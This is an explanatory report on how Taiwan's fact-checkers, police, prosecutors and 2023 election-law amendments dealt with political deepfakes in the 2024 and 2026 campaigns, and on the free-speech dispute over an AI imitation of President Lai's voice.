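# The Taiwan FactCheck Center and Taiwan's legal and government response to deepfakes

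## What is the Taiwan FactCheck Center, and what deepfakes has it faced?

The Taiwan FactCheck Center (TFC) is a nonprofit organization that investigates rumors, images and recordings circulating in Taiwan and publishes its findings. Two media-reform groups, Taiwan Media Watch and the Association for Quality Journalism, founded it in 2018. Since 2023 it has also investigated political deepfakes, which are audio, video or images made or altered by computer so that a real person seems to say or do something they didn't. In 2023 the legislature amended the election laws to punish deepfakes of candidates and require online platforms to remove them. Government ministries also respond to false stories themselves, quickly and often with jokes.

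Taiwan has three main parties. The Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) has held the presidency since 2016, first under Tsai Ing-wen and since May 2024 under Lai Ching-te. The Kuomintang (KMT), which is friendlier to Beijing, is the larger opposition party. The Taiwan People's Party (TPP), which is smaller and newer, ran Ko Wen-je for president in January 2024. Beijing claims Taiwan as its own territory and regards the DPP as separatist.

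Researchers have documented many Chinese attempts to sway Taiwanese voters but have had less success measuring their effect. Radio Free Asia's *Media Watch*, written just before the 2024 vote, described a shift from direct attacks toward subtler methods, such as feeding doubt about the United States and reviving old rumors about egg shortages. IORG, a research group in Taiwan, found that 44 of 84 narratives skeptical of the United States had started in Taiwan, and Chinese actors tended to amplify existing narratives. *As Taiwan voted, Beijing spammed AI avatars, faked paternity tests*, an analysis by the Australian think tank ASPI, identified at least two China-based groups at work in the 2024 election and judged that they probably had minimal impact on the integrity of the result.

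Several bodies respond to false material. The police and the Ministry of Justice's Investigation Bureau examine suspect recordings and look for the people behind them. The Central Election Commission (CEC), which runs elections, rebuts claims of fraud. Ministries correct false stories about their own work, and platform companies such as Meta, which owns Facebook and Threads, remove posts and accounts. Independent fact-checkers, including the center, MyGoPen and Fact Link, work alongside them.

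### From tip to published check

The center and MyGoPen both work on rumors that members of the public report to them, according to the Taipei Times. *事實查核工作如何面對 AI時代的資訊操弄* (陳, 2026), by Fact Link's founder, who worked as a fact-checker from 2019 to 2024, describes using a chatbot on the messaging app LINE to stay in touch with individual readers. Fact-checkers also need to work quickly. On election night in 2020, a clip spread in which a poll worker seemed to call out a vote for candidate number 2 and record it for number 3. Colleagues of 陳 found the explanation in the clip's soundtrack within 15 minutes of receiving it.

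Checkers next look for the original footage. Comparing it with the suspected fake is often enough to show whether it was altered, and in its published cases the center relies on this more than on software. *2024 Presidential Election* (Chou, 2023) explains that the center has access to detection tools through two Taiwanese bodies, the National Institute of Cyber Security and the Institute for Information Industry. But Summer Chen, then the center's chief editor, told Radio Free Asia that reliable detection had not yet caught up with recent advances in AI. The center therefore also asks outside experts about voices and images before it publishes a report.

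For the 2024 campaign, the center added checks of the candidates' own statements and policies. These checks gave an explanation instead of a simple verdict of right or wrong, and the center updated them when a candidate issued a correction. The center says on its website that donors have no influence over its checks.

### Three suspected deepfakes in the 2024 campaign

On December 25, 2023, less than three weeks before the vote, the center published Li's analysis of the false audio and video it had seen so far. *Seeing is not believing* distinguishes deepfakes, which are made with machine learning, from cheapfakes, which are made with older and simpler methods such as retouching a photograph, changing the speed of a clip or giving genuine footage a false caption. Cheapfakes were still more common, and Li called election deepfakes "relatively few". The deepfakes mostly made politicians appear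 to say things they hadn't said, while many cheapfakes concerned the voting process, including an old video about rigged counting that resurfaced with a slightly altered story.

The earliest of the three suspected deepfakes was an audio file that several media outlets received by email in August 2023. The sender offered an "inside story" about a visit to the United States by Lai, who was then vice president. In the recording, which lasted about 58 seconds, a voice resembling Ko's criticized the trip and alleged that Lai's team had paid people eight hundred dollars each to attend a welcoming party. The TPP denied that Ko had said any of this and took the file to the Investigation Bureau, which concluded that it was most likely a deepfake.

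The verdict was only "most likely," and Li doesn't describe the tests behind it. Li also doesn't mention a genuine recording from which the clip was made, and without one an examiner has little to go on but the sound of the voice. The missing detail matters because the finding came from a government agency and the recording accused the sitting vice president, although in this case an opposition party wanted the same answer. The clip went to newsrooms first, so it had to fool journalists. That September the center met senior managers from more than 20 media outlets, and in October it ran a two-day verification workshop. Chou reports that Chen cited the Ko audio as one sign of a growing trend.

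In November 2023, while the KMT and the TPP were negotiating a joint presidential ticket, an obscure YouTube account posted a video in which Lai seemed to say that the two parties represented mainstream opinion and that their candidates would make a good team, whichever of them ran for president. The center found the original footage, from November 16, in which Lai had said the opposite on both points. Someone had cut out parts of the speech. The lips in the clip did not match the words, and the voice was close to Lai's but lower, with a faintly artificial tone.

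The center was certain that Lai never said these things, but not that AI was used to fake the audio. Experts told it that AI tools could have made or altered the voice. The picture was crudely edited with conventional tools, so the clip is about as much a cheapfake as a deepfake.

The remaining case was a TikTok video from December in which Xi Jinping, China's leader, appeared to urge the Taiwanese to cherish their right to vote and not mess it up. The center traced the pictures to 2018 news footage of a meeting at which Xi talked mainly about talent and innovation and did not mention Taiwan. It judged that deepfake technology had most likely altered Xi's expression and lips, because the video showed a thin line across his forehead and odd edges around his face. One of the earliest accounts to post the video regularly made fun of Xi, and Li thinks the video began as satire. Other users then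 added text presenting it as a sign of Xi's support for KMT and TPP candidates.

The chief editor of MyGoPen told Radio Free Asia that fakes grew harder to debunk as the vote approached. The center's *Seeing is not believing (part II)* (Li, 2024) follows AI videos from the last weeks of the campaign. After the polls closed, fact-checkers faced dozens of videos about the count. The best known, which needed no AI, showed a woman recording a vote in the wrong candidate's column. Its editor had cut the part where voters spotted the mistake and election workers corrected it. The Taipei Times reported that MyGoPen explained that video and the center debunked several others.

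### What had changed by the 2026 local elections

AI videos continued to appear between the two elections. During the 2025 campaign to recall legislators, altered videos showed former president Tsai endorsing the recall and drew thousands of interactions, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Video of Tsai Ing-wen Used in Political Disinformation Campaign* (2025). The Taiwan FactCheck Center's *Artificial Applause* examines YouTube channels that flattered Taiwan, using AI avatars to tell stories about foreign nobles miraculously cured by Taiwanese doctors and, later, about diplomatic events that never happened. In July 2026, the center published an investigation of medical scams that use deepfakes of doctors (Taiwan FactCheck Center, 2026).

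A much larger political case became public days before the local elections of November 28, 2026. BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, and The Reporter, an independent Taiwanese outlet, traced more than 500 fake videos attacking the DPP to a network with links to China. *九合一選舉倒數！BBC、《報導者》揭中國利用AI深偽技術介選台灣* (洪, 2026), an article on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, summarizes the findings. Most of the videos carried the watermark "noxparable" or came from accounts of that name. The videos had drawn tens of millions of views since May 2025, more than half of them in the four months before the vote.

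Some of the videos made claims that a fact-checker could test. One set alleged that Lai held a US green card and would abandon Taiwan in a war, which the Presidential Office denied. Another revived an old claim that Tsai had faked her doctorate from the London School of Economics, although the school had confirmed the degree in 2019. Other videos simply ridiculed them, showing Lai in a McDonald's uniform or children's clothes and Tsai doing a pop dance. Rating such videos "false" does little, since few viewers would have taken them for real. The network also portrayed some KMT candidates favorably. One of them, Ko Chih-en, appeared in an invented classroom fight with Puma Shen (Shen Pao-yang), the DPP's candidate for mayor of Taipei.

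The evidence for the link to China is circumstantial. According to 洪, some of the accounts that spread the videos had ties to Borderless, a Chinese company that Taiwan's National Security Bureau had earlier accused of running influence operations. Many accounts that posed as Taiwanese sometimes used simplified characters, the script of mainland China, and most of the accounts listed locations in mainland China or Hong Kong. They also posted mainly during office hours, which suggests paid staff but doesn't show where they worked, because Taiwan and China share a time zone. Together, the evidence makes a good case that people in China ran much of the network, but it doesn't establish who paid for it.

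The same company seems to have come up in June. 台灣好新聞's *163個粉專同步散布假警報 民進黨：中國網軍企圖干擾年底選舉* (2026) carried a DPP statement about 163 Facebook pages that had posted false emergency alerts almost simultaneously. More than nine in ten had managers outside Taiwan, and the party cited media reports of a suspected tie to a "Borderless" group in Hebei, a province in northern China. The DPP was the network's main target and was competing in the election, so its statement adds little independent evidence.

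*China’s Disinformation Operations in Taiwan Are Changing with AI* (Jao, 2026) describes a post on a Chinese content farm that still contained a line of the AI prompt, asking for a rewrite in traditional characters for Taiwanese readers in no more than 500 words. The line was removed within two minutes, but researchers found it in the post's editing history. Taiwanese officials reported nearly 2,700 suspect Threads accounts to Meta, according to Reuters' *Taiwan tells Meta thousands of China-linked accounts seek to influence elections* (2026). The News International's *Taiwan flags 2,700 China-linked Threads accounts ahead of Nov. 28 elections* (2026) adds that Meta removed the accounts and that officials alleged 2,150 AI videos. After the vote, Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese research group, found that posts from 100 suspected China-linked Threads accounts had attracted more than 25 million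 views, according to CNA's *Suspected China-linked Threads accounts targeted Taiwan polls with thousands of posts* (2026).

The "relatively few" deepfakes in 2023 and the 500 in 2026 do not give a growth rate, because Li described what had reached one fact-checking organization, while the BBC and The Reporter went looking for the output of one network. Deepfakes clearly became far more numerous, but these numbers cannot show whether they overtook cheapfakes.

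Some of the false material came from within Taiwan. By November 16 the police had handled 251 cases of election disinformation and referred 145 of them, involving 193 Taiwanese suspects, for further investigation, according to *Tackling doubt and distrust* (Chew, 2026). A senior police official told reporters that tracing posts to China was hard because the people responsible hide behind virtual private networks. Fakes also targeted the KMT, whose Taipei mayor, Chiang Wan-an, went to the police over a mock film poster that showed him as a gunman eliminating "three evils", one of them Shen.

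### The Shen drug video

The most widely shared deepfake of Shen was a clip of about 23 seconds in which a man who resembled the candidate breathed out white smoke and stared dazedly. Accounts shared it with the claim that someone had dug up footage of Shen's past drug use. Radio Free Asia's *台北市长选举热战 查核组织揭AI深伪影片* (2026) describes a check by Fact Link and does not credit the Taiwan FactCheck Center with any part in it.

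Ma Li-hsin, who directs investigations at Fact Link, said the man at first did not look much like Shen. The team then found the source, a video by a Chinese influencer with the same background and small details. Someone had swapped in a face resembling Shen's and made minor adjustments with AI. Hsu Chih-chung, a professor at National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University who works on detecting AI images, confirmed that AI had generated part of the picture. This evidence is stronger than what the Investigation Bureau had for the Ko audio, because anyone can compare the two videos. Ma likened the method to the one used for the 2023 video of Lai, where the forger had also started from real footage.

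Fact Link had less evidence about who made the clip. It looked at the earliest accounts it could find spreading the video on Threads, TikTok and Facebook. One had posted malicious deepfakes before, one gave its location as China, and another posted only AI political memes. A Threads account had a matching Instagram account with no followers, which Fact Link took as a sign that no real person was behind it. These are reasons to distrust the accounts, but the accounts that shared the video early may not have made it.

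Shen denied the video and took legal action. By then, a fake audio clip about kickbacks on American arms purchases was also circulating. Shen told reporters that people abroad had posted many of these fakes but that many Taiwanese had shared them, and warned that sharing them could also be a crime (周, 2026, *遭AI深偽「利用美軍購收回扣」 沈伯洋提告、提醒「轉傳也有刑事責任」*).

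## What do the 2023 amendments do, and have they been used?

The legislature passed the deepfake amendments in May 2023, less than eight months before the presidential election, and Tsai promulgated them in June. Legislators added nearly identical provisions to two acts, one for the president and vice president and one for all other elected offices. Each act now has a procedure for removing deepfakes of candidates and a heavier prison sentence for using one to sway a vote. The two parts work independently, so prosecutors can bring charges without a takedown request, and a platform may have to remove a video even if nobody can find its maker.

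### How a candidate gets a deepfake removed

Article 51-3 of *公職人員選舉罷免法* (2026), the Public Officials Election and Recall Act, sets out the procedure for every office below the presidency. Candidates, prospective candidates, officials facing a recall vote and the lead proposer of a recall petition can use it, but only against fakes of themselves. The procedure is available from the day of the election notice, or the day the authorities declare a recall valid, to the day before the vote.

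The presidential act has a matching Article 47-3. The official reasons in *總統副總統選舉罷免法部分條文修正草案條文對照表*, a table of the draft amendments to that act, define a prospective candidate as someone who has opened a political donation account with the approval of the Control Yuan, the government's watchdog branch. A person who then fails to register as a candidate loses the protection.

Both acts define a deepfake as a false portrayal of a person's words or actions, made by computer synthesis or other technological means, that is convincing enough for others to take as real. The definition doesn't mention AI, so a crudely spliced clip could qualify if it made a candidate appear to say something they never said. Genuine old footage with a false caption probably would not, because nobody has fabricated the person's words or actions.

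The applicant fills in a form, pays a fee and asks the police to examine the recording. If the police find that it is a deepfake, the applicant sends the police's forensic report to the broadcaster or platform with a written request for removal, and sends a copy to the election commission running that election. Within two days, a broadcaster must stop airing the material, and an online platform must take it down or restrict access to it. For six months, or longer if there is a lawsuit, the company must also keep the recording, its usage logs and any information about who paid to run it, so that investigators can look for the people who spread it.

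A company that leaves the material up faces a fine of NT$200,000 to NT$10 million and an order to correct the failure, and the commission can fine it again if it misses the new deadline. Failing to keep the records carries a smaller fine. For foreign websites, the drafters of the presidential amendments planned for Taiwanese internet providers to add a clause to their standard contracts that let them cut off access, modeled on the handling of overseas scam calls.

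A candidate needs the police report to use this procedure. The drafters classed the police finding as a notification rather than an administrative decision, so nobody can appeal it. A candidate whose report is inconclusive cannot use the procedure to compel removal.

### The crime

Article 104 punishes anyone who spreads rumors or false claims to get a candidate elected or defeated, or to make a recall pass or fail, if the claims could harm the public or another person. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. In 2023 the legislature raised it to seven years for someone who commits the offense with a deepfake of a candidate, an official facing recall or a lead proposer. If the offender acted for profit, a court can increase either sentence by up to half, to a maximum of ten and a half years for a deepfake, and can add a fine of NT$2 million to NT$10 million. Article 90 of the presidential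 act carries the same penalties. The drafters justified the heavier sentence by arguing that people struggle to tell deepfakes from the truth, so they do more damage than a rumor told by a third party.

Unlike the removal procedure, Article 104 has no opening date and doesn't require a forensic report. But prosecutors still have to prove in court that the recording is false and that the defendant meant to affect the result.

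Sharing a fake that someone else made can be illegal. *彰化地檢署揭選前慎防假訊息與AI深偽* (林明佑, 2026) reports that the police chief of Changhua County, in central Taiwan, warned on a podcast in October 2026 that saying "I only reposted it" does not protect a person legally. Investigators look at what the person shared, how widely, whether they checked it first and whether they knew it might be untrue. The county's prosecutors, who produce the podcast, added that an election claim that turns out to be wrong is not automatically a crime, and that sharp criticism of a candidate's policies is not a crime.

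### Three years without a removal request

No candidate seems to have completed the removal procedure in its first three years, which included the 2024 presidential and legislative elections and the 2025 recall campaign. According to *Taiwan's Election Needs a Deepfake Law That Works* (Lin, 2026), an opinion article published on October 1, Lin urged the CEC's open-data advisory group to disclose how many requests the commission had received, and the group confirmed that there had been none as of May 2026.

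Lin's first explanation is that the law protects too few people for too short a time. The election notice typically comes 40 to 120 days before the vote, but the fake Ko audio appeared in August 2023, about five months before the vote, so Ko had no right to demand its removal.

The limit on who can apply may matter even more than the limit on timing. Former president Tsai could not have used the procedure against the altered videos in 2025 that showed her endorsing the recall, because she was neither facing recall nor leading a petition. She and Lai could not have used it against the "noxparable" videos of 2026 either, because they were not running for local office. For the same reason, Lai could not have used it against the imitation of his voice that set off a political dispute that July.

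The other obstacle is proving that a video is fake. In 2023 a video circulated that purported to show Cheng Wen-tsan, then the vice premier, entering a hotel room with a woman. The police said they could not conclusively show that it was inauthentic. Cheng was not a candidate, so he could not have used Article 51-3 anyway, but the same result would have blocked a candidate, because the procedure requires a finding that the video is synthetic. Detection software only estimates how likely that is, and an examiner without the original footage may be unable to make a finding. An inconclusive result can also hurt the candidate politically, since opponents can present the failure to prove the video fake as a sign that it is real.

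These explanations don't account for every case. The altered video of Lai from November 2023 was close to an ideal case for the new law. It showed a presidential candidate, it appeared after the election notice, and the police could have compared it with the original speech, which the center found. Yet if the CEC's count is right, Lai's campaign never filed a removal request. The campaign may have seen little need for one once fact-checkers had found the original, or complained to the platform directly, as anyone can under a platform's own rules. The count of zero also covers only the last step of the procedure, so it would not include a candidate who applied to the police but didn't get a usable finding.

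### The first removals

In late August 2026, the Ministry of Digital Affairs set up an online channel for candidates to report election deepfakes. According to 林明佑, a candidate uploads the police forensic report and proves their identity with a government-issued digital certificate, and the ministry speeds up the notice to the platform. The CEC's website offers a request form, a flowchart and answers to common questions. The channel didn't change who could apply, when they could apply, or the need for a police report.

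An early attempt to use the law came from Changhua, where Chen Su-yueh, a DPP legislator, was running for county magistrate. According to 曾 (2026), in *遭深偽AI製作不實影片 民進黨陳素月總部提告*, a fake clip showed two other contenders sighing about how hard the race was and a figure resembling Chen replying that she could win lying down. Chen's party colleagues said that someone had paid to promote such videos as advertisements on social media, according to 劉 (2026), in *控AI深偽影片抹黑 陳素月競選團隊報案*. If the clip counted as campaign advertising, the payment could help investigators, because the act requires media companies to keep records of such advertisements for four years and to refuse buyers from abroad, including mainland China.

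Chen's campaign reported the fake to the police on September 9. At a press conference the next day, the campaign said it had formally written to the platforms, citing the election act and demanding removal within two days. This seems to conflict with Lin, who wrote on October 1 that press coverage in the previous week had again reported zero requests.

Nothing published so far settles the question, but the most likely explanation is that the campaign's letter was not a complete Article 51-3 request. In *陳素月競選團隊遏止AI深偽抹黑*, 林明佑 (2026) writes that the campaign showed reporters its own comparison of the footage and a police receipt for the complaint. A receipt proves only that someone filed a complaint, and the article mentions neither a forensic report nor a copy of the letter to an election commission. Without the forensic report, the platforms would not have had to meet the two-day deadline.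 Another possibility is that the campaign sent a copy to the county election commission and the CEC's count missed it, since Article 51-3 requires a copy to go only to the commission running the election.

The first removals that clearly went through the new channel involved fakes of Puma Shen. The recording about arms kickbacks spread on Threads shortly after midnight on October 30. The interior minister, Liu Shyh-fang, responded that day by urging candidates to send suspected deepfakes to the police and citing the two-day rule, according to 三立新聞網's *深偽音檔抹黑沈伯洋！劉世芳喊話送警方鑑識系統* (2026). Shen's campaign reported a Threads post through the ministry's channel on October 30, and it came down the next day. The post probably contained the kickback recording. If so, the police must have examined it within about a day.

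The second removal, on November 5, was much faster. The campaign had found another video on Facebook Reels that faked Shen's voice, and already had a forensic report from the police. A spokesperson gave the timings in 三立新聞網's *AI深偽沈伯洋聲音！數發部與Meta「73分鐘」通報＋下架假訊息* (2026). The campaign filed its report online at 11:43 a.m. Within three minutes the Ministry of Digital Affairs had checked it, asked Meta to remove the video and notified the election commission. Meta took the video down at 12:56 p.m., 73 minutes after the filing.

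The ministry was presumably relying on the police, since three minutes is enough to check a candidate's identity and paperwork but hardly enough to examine a recording afresh. The 73 minutes cover only the last stage of the procedure, which can take about an hour when the platform cooperates. They leave out the time the police needed for their report and the time the video had been on Facebook before that, so they don't measure how long voters could watch the fake. The Threads recording had drawn about a thousand reposts and comments within 21 hours, according to 東森美洲電視's *AI變聲沈伯洋音檔散佈 發文者遭聲押10萬交保* (2026).

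The campaign supplied the timings itself, and it was praising a ministry in its own party's government. Still, others can easily check a removal by Meta, and the spokesperson's account is specific. Lin's description of the law as unused was accurate for the law's first three years but out of date within a month of publication. Both known successes involved the same well-resourced campaign in the country's most closely watched race. It is unknown whether a candidate for village office could get a police report as quickly.

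### An indictment for reposting

The kickback recording also led to the prosecution under Article 104 of a 49-year-old man from Zhongli, a district of Taoyuan in northern Taiwan. Taoyuan prosecutors say he saw the video on a Facebook page at around midnight on October 30, downloaded it to his phone without checking it, and posted it publicly on Threads at about 12:30 a.m. (詹, 2026, *散播沈伯洋收回扣深偽影音！ 桃檢火速起訴求刑1年*). The subtitles presented the video as a suspected private recording of Shen, and the voice claimed to have used Kuma Academy, a civil-defense training group that Shen co-founded, to collect the kickbacks.

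Investigators arrested the man that afternoon and seized his phone. Prosecutors asked the court to detain him, but the judge set bail at NT$100,000 and barred him from leaving Taiwan. The court said it had so far seen no evidence that he was an accomplice of whoever made the audio, 東森美洲電視 reported. 三立新聞網's *快訊／捏造沈伯洋「吸毒收回扣」！中壢男遭拘提 桃院裁定10萬交保* reported that he had admitted to reposting the video and that the court considered him a flight risk because he held a foreign passport.

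On November 20, eight days before the vote, prosecutors announced that they had indicted him for spreading false material with intent to make a candidate lose. They asked for one year in prison, out of a maximum of seven. They argued that he had shared the video without checking it, damaged Shen's reputation and helped deepfakes disrupt the election. News outlets had reported no verdict by early December.

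His intent may be the hardest part to prove. Article 104 requires an aim to affect the result, and failing to check a video shows only carelessness. A court could infer that aim from the content, the timing and how the man presented the post, but someone who believed the video was genuine has a plausible defense. The case also shows that a person who shares a fake from a traceable account is much easier to find than the person who made it. The man found the video on someone else's page, and prosecutors described its maker only as unknown.

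Prosecutors handled an earlier fake of Shen more leniently and outside the election law. A Taipei man had combined a photograph of Shen with one of a naked woman, in a scene suggesting drug use, and posted it online. Prosecutors treated it as aggravated defamation and deferred prosecution after the man confessed, deleted the post, published an apology and obtained Shen's forgiveness, according to 三立新聞網's *拿沈伯洋照片造假合成情色照貼上網 北市男認罪取得原諒獲緩刑* (2026). At the end of October, asked about the kickback audio, Shen told reporters that people who had reposted earlier fakes had apologized and been forgiven, but that there were now so many that legal action was needed to curb them, 周 reported.

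### The police totals and a plan to go further

On December 3, five days after the local elections, the Interior Ministry reported that police had handled 316 cases of election disinformation during the campaign and referred 188 of them, involving 249 people, according to 林 (2026), in *選舉期間警受理假訊息316案 移送188件、多集中FB與Threads*. Most of the material had spread on Facebook and Threads. 三立新聞網's *選戰倒數10天！驚見「抹黑、作票傳言」滿天飛 刑事局：已查辦193人* (2026) reported that more than half of the cases police had counted by mid-November dated from September or later.

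The ministry counted deepfakes separately. Police had identified 21, of which 13 involved the election law. It is unclear whether any of the 21 are also among the 316, so the two figures can't be used to calculate the share of disinformation that used deepfakes. The 13 are also not a count of candidates' requests for platforms to remove deepfakes, because police can investigate under Article 104 without such a request. The police figure reflects what people reported and what investigators could establish, and it is far below the number of fakes in circulation. The "noxparable" network alone produced hundreds.

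Prosecutors cannot reach many of the people behind such material. Police traced accounts that spread purported sexual images of a candidate to internet addresses in South Korea, India and Singapore, but the operators had again hidden their identities. In such cases, a platform can remove the material even if prosecutors never find a suspect.

The election act currently sets a compulsory removal deadline only for deepfakes. Platforms decide under their own rules whether to remove other election disinformation. The head of the National Police Agency, Chang Jung-hsin, said that the act clearly covers only deepfake audio and video, and that false text and images might require an amendment. The Interior Ministry said it would work with other agencies and the companies on a removal mechanism for disinformation. That would be a much larger task than verifying deepfakes, where the police have to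 establish whether a person really said or did what a recording shows. Some authority would have to rule, during a campaign, on whether a written claim about a candidate's record or a vote count was true.

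## Does the law threaten free speech?

Article 11 of Taiwan's constitution protects freedom of speech, but the courts have long allowed the state to punish some false statements. In *The Free Speech Recession Hits Home*, the law professor Hui-Chieh Su describes a two-track doctrine that Taiwan's judges took from the United States. Limits on what people say get strict scrutiny, while limits on the time, place and manner of speech get a more lenient review. The deepfake provisions would probably face the stricter test, because they target videos for what a politician appears to say or do in them.

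In 2000, the Grand Justices, who then ruled on constitutional questions, upheld the offense of criminal defamation but narrowed it in Interpretation 509. A court must acquit a speaker who had reasonable grounds to believe a damaging statement, even if the speaker can't prove it was true.

Article 104, the older crime of spreading falsehoods to sway an election, applies a similar idea to campaigns. Su cites it as proof that even political speech can bring a criminal penalty. The 2023 amendments lengthened the sentence for deepfakes but kept the basic offense, much as legislators had mostly raised the penalties for existing speech crimes between 2015 and 2022. This half of the amendments therefore has a fairly secure legal basis. The reasoning of Interpretation 509 would still help someone who had good grounds to think a fake was real, but it would help less if the person never checked, as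 prosecutors allege of the man they indicted over the Shen recording.

The removal procedure has less precedent behind it because a video can be taken down before any court has found it unlawful. In a 2017 ruling on advertising, the justices applied a "direct, immediate, and irreparable harms test" to rules that restrain speech before publication, according to The Future of Free Speech's *List of Relevant Laws Impacting Free Speech (Taiwan) (2015-2022)*. Su notes that they relaxed the standard a few months later in a case about prisoners' writing. The test may not apply to a takedown, which comes after publication. If it did, a candidate could argue that a deepfake on the eve of a vote does this kind of harm, because people can't vote again after learning that the video is fake.

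No court has settled the matter. Lin points out that the law went more than three years without a constitutional challenge, but that is weak evidence that it would survive one, because until the end of October 2026 no known removal had given anyone a reason to sue.

### The imitation of Lai's voice

The loudest argument about deepfakes and free speech concerned a video that the 2023 amendments didn't cover. On July 24, 2026, Wei Chun-yu, a satirist who used to run the KMT's new media department, released an 88-second film about cooking oil contaminated with benzopyrene, a carcinogen. Its title, 油不得你, puns on a phrase meaning "it's not up to you" by using the character for "oil". Over news footage and AI images, a voice that Lin calls nearly indistinguishable from Lai's introduced itself as benzopyrene and explained what it does to the body. The film promoted a KMT protest to be held the next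 day, and Chiang Wan-an, the mayor of Taipei, later said he had asked Wei's team to make the film.

Police went to Wei's home on July 25 after a member of the public complained. Wei had already left for the protest, so they found only his father. In 王敬 (2026), *刑事局登門關切《油不得你》*, Wei said the officers were polite and told him they weren't "demanding" that he take the film down, only suggesting that he assess the matter himself. His father, who had lived under martial law, asked what gave them the right and later told Wei it was just like the old days.

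The police account is closer to Wei's than the political row suggests. According to the Central News Agency's *「油不得你」影片疑涉偽造文書罪* (2026), the Criminal Investigation Bureau said it had warned that people might mistake the voice for the president's and had advised Wei to consider changing or removing the film, but hadn't forced him to. Both sides therefore agree that the police raised the subject of removal, and disagree about whether that counts as asking for it. The police had no removal order, but advice from officers at the front door carries more weight than a viewer's complaint.

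The bureau's analysis found that the narration had features typical of AI-generated audio. The Interior Ministry, which oversees the police, said the film might involve forgery, defamation and violations of personal-data law, Lin reports. On July 28 Taipei prosecutors opened a preliminary case for forging a "quasi-private document", a category under which criminal law treats a recording like a written document. They named no defendant. They judged that the film was unrelated to any election, so they kept the case out of their new center for major deepfakes, which they had set up to keep AI from interfering in elections, according to 劉昌松 (2026), *《油不得你》疑深偽賴清德音訊*.

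Because Lai wasn't a candidate, neither Article 51-3 nor the longer sentence for deepfakes in Article 104 applied. The film also appeared 127 days before the vote, too early for the usual removal window under Article 51-3. The police used general criminal law instead, which isn't limited to a campaign period or a list of protected people, so the election law's narrow drafting did little to protect a satirist from a police visit.

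The film wasn't necessarily illegal just because AI made the voice. A lawyer with 20 years in practice told the Central News Agency that deepfakes aren't always unlawful, but that one which ordinary people would take for the real person could amount to forgery, fraud or defamation (*AI冒用總統聲音*, 2026). Wei argued that nobody could be misled, since the film identifies its narrator as benzopyrene at the start. He has a point, because a president is unlikely to narrate an advertisement for a protest against his own government.

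The Presidential Office argued that the law protects parody but not the use of a person's voice without consent. The lawyer Huang Hsiu-lan similarly said that voices and likenesses involve personality rights and data protection even in creative work, according to 詹詠淇 (2026), *創意還侵權？*. Politicians seldom agree to be mocked, however, so a strict consent rule would outlaw nearly every realistic vocal parody, however obvious the joke. The rule makes more sense as a ban on passing off a copied voice as the real one, but then each case depends on whether listeners would believe the voice was real.

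The KMT accused the government of enforcing the law selectively. Chen I-hsin, who runs the party's communications, said officials had spent more than a month on the contaminated oil without establishing the truth but took one day to visit a critic. He also asked whether the police had finished their forensic analysis before the visit and, if not, on what legal basis they had suggested removal (台灣好新聞, *韋淳祐疑用深偽模仿賴總統聲*, 2026). That is a good question, because even a candidate needs a forensic report before seeking removal, yet the police seem to have felt free to suggest it to Wei within a day.

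The DPP answered that opposition politicians had also taken legal action over AI imitations. Ko Wen-je and the KMT legislator Lu Ming-che had both done so over imitations of their voices, and police had arrested a man in March 2026, according to 杜冠霖 (2026), *非首例！*. These cases undercut any claim that only the DPP wants such imitations investigated, but they don't show that the police treat both sides alike. Showing that would require a comparable satire of an opposition leader and a record of how quickly the police responded. Fan Yun, an officer of the DPP's legislative caucus, said free speech doesn't extend to forgery, disinformation or defamation, but left it to the courts to decide whether this film broke the law (the Central News Agency's *AI仿造總統聲音掀爭議*, 2026).

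The courts don't seem to have had the chance to rule on this. On August 3 Wei released a sequel that again imitated Lai, and the two parties filed complaints against each other's politicians. The original film was still online in early October. By early December no news outlet appeared to have reported an indictment or a decision to drop the case.

In September, prosecutors dropped a separate copyright complaint that the makers of the television drama *Zero Day Attack* had filed against Wei and two former KMT spokespeople over a video from the recall campaign. 黃建豪 (2026), *零日攻擊告《萊爾校長》吞敗*, reports that one of the spokespeople, Yang Chih-yu, complained that repeated questioning had taken up their time and energy and could discourage other creators. That complaint came from a private company, but an open criminal case can wear a satirist down in the same way, even if it never reaches a judge.

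### Satire, labels and the wording of the law

Lin objects that Article 51-3 leaves the police, not judges, to separate deception from legitimate satire. The act sets no objective standard for how convincing a fake must be. An examiner can often tell whether a voice is synthetic, but detection software can't determine whether an audience would believe it.

The rest of the procedure makes this objection stronger. The police belong to a government led by one of the competing parties, and nobody can appeal their finding. If a platform removes a satirist's video, the satirist gets no hearing. The platform could refuse to remove it and contest the fine, but it has little reason to take that risk for one user's video. Lin's criticism has less force against Article 104, because a judge decides those cases.

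Chin Meng-hua, who heads the Institute of Technology Law at National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University, worries more about the audience. He accepts satirical films, animation and memes as ways for citizens to hold a government to account. But he argues that an imitation good enough to mislead people is no longer just humor and may be a crime, according to 陶本和 (2026), *陽明交大科法所長：AI政治宣傳不能沒界線*. Chin imagines a forger who wakes every voter in a district at midnight with calls in a candidate's cloned voice. The candidate loses, and people learn only afterwards that the calls were fake. He also fears that widespread fakes will make people assume everything is false.

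The wording of Article 51-3 is consistent with Chin's view, since it makes no exception for satire. His midnight calls are an easy case, though, because nothing in them signals a joke. Wei's film did signal that it was a joke, and nobody has published evidence of how many viewers thought the voice was Lai's. The better argument for Chin's side is that a joke can lose its context as it spreads, as probably happened with the 2023 TikTok video of Xi.

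Chin's main preventive measure would require anyone who uses AI to imitate a person's voice or image in political material to disclose it clearly. Labeling is milder than removal because the audience can still see the film. But Chin also wants clearer penalties for fakes presented as genuine, and he wants platforms to identify, label and take down such material faster.

Under Article 51-3, platforms can't add a label instead of removing a video or restricting access to it. A prominently labeled parody might fall outside the definition, since fewer people would believe it, but the act doesn't guarantee this.

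Wei's own follow-up film, released on July 27, shows that a label can inform viewers but also easily become part of the satire. It told viewers that AI had produced the voices and some of the pictures. It also opened by insisting that it had absolutely nothing to do with Mr. Lai Ching-te, which was plainly a joke (上報, *《油不得你》風波後再出片！*, 2026). But anyone could cut off the AI notice before reposting a clip, and a forger who wants to deceive voters won't add one. A labeling rule would therefore help honest satirists most, by giving them a clear way to stay within the law.

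Compulsory labels could also violate the freedom not to speak. Su reports that in 2022 the Constitutional Court barred courts from ordering people to apologize publicly because such orders violate this freedom. Stating the fact that AI made a voice is a much smaller burden than apologizing, so a labeling requirement would have a better chance of being upheld.

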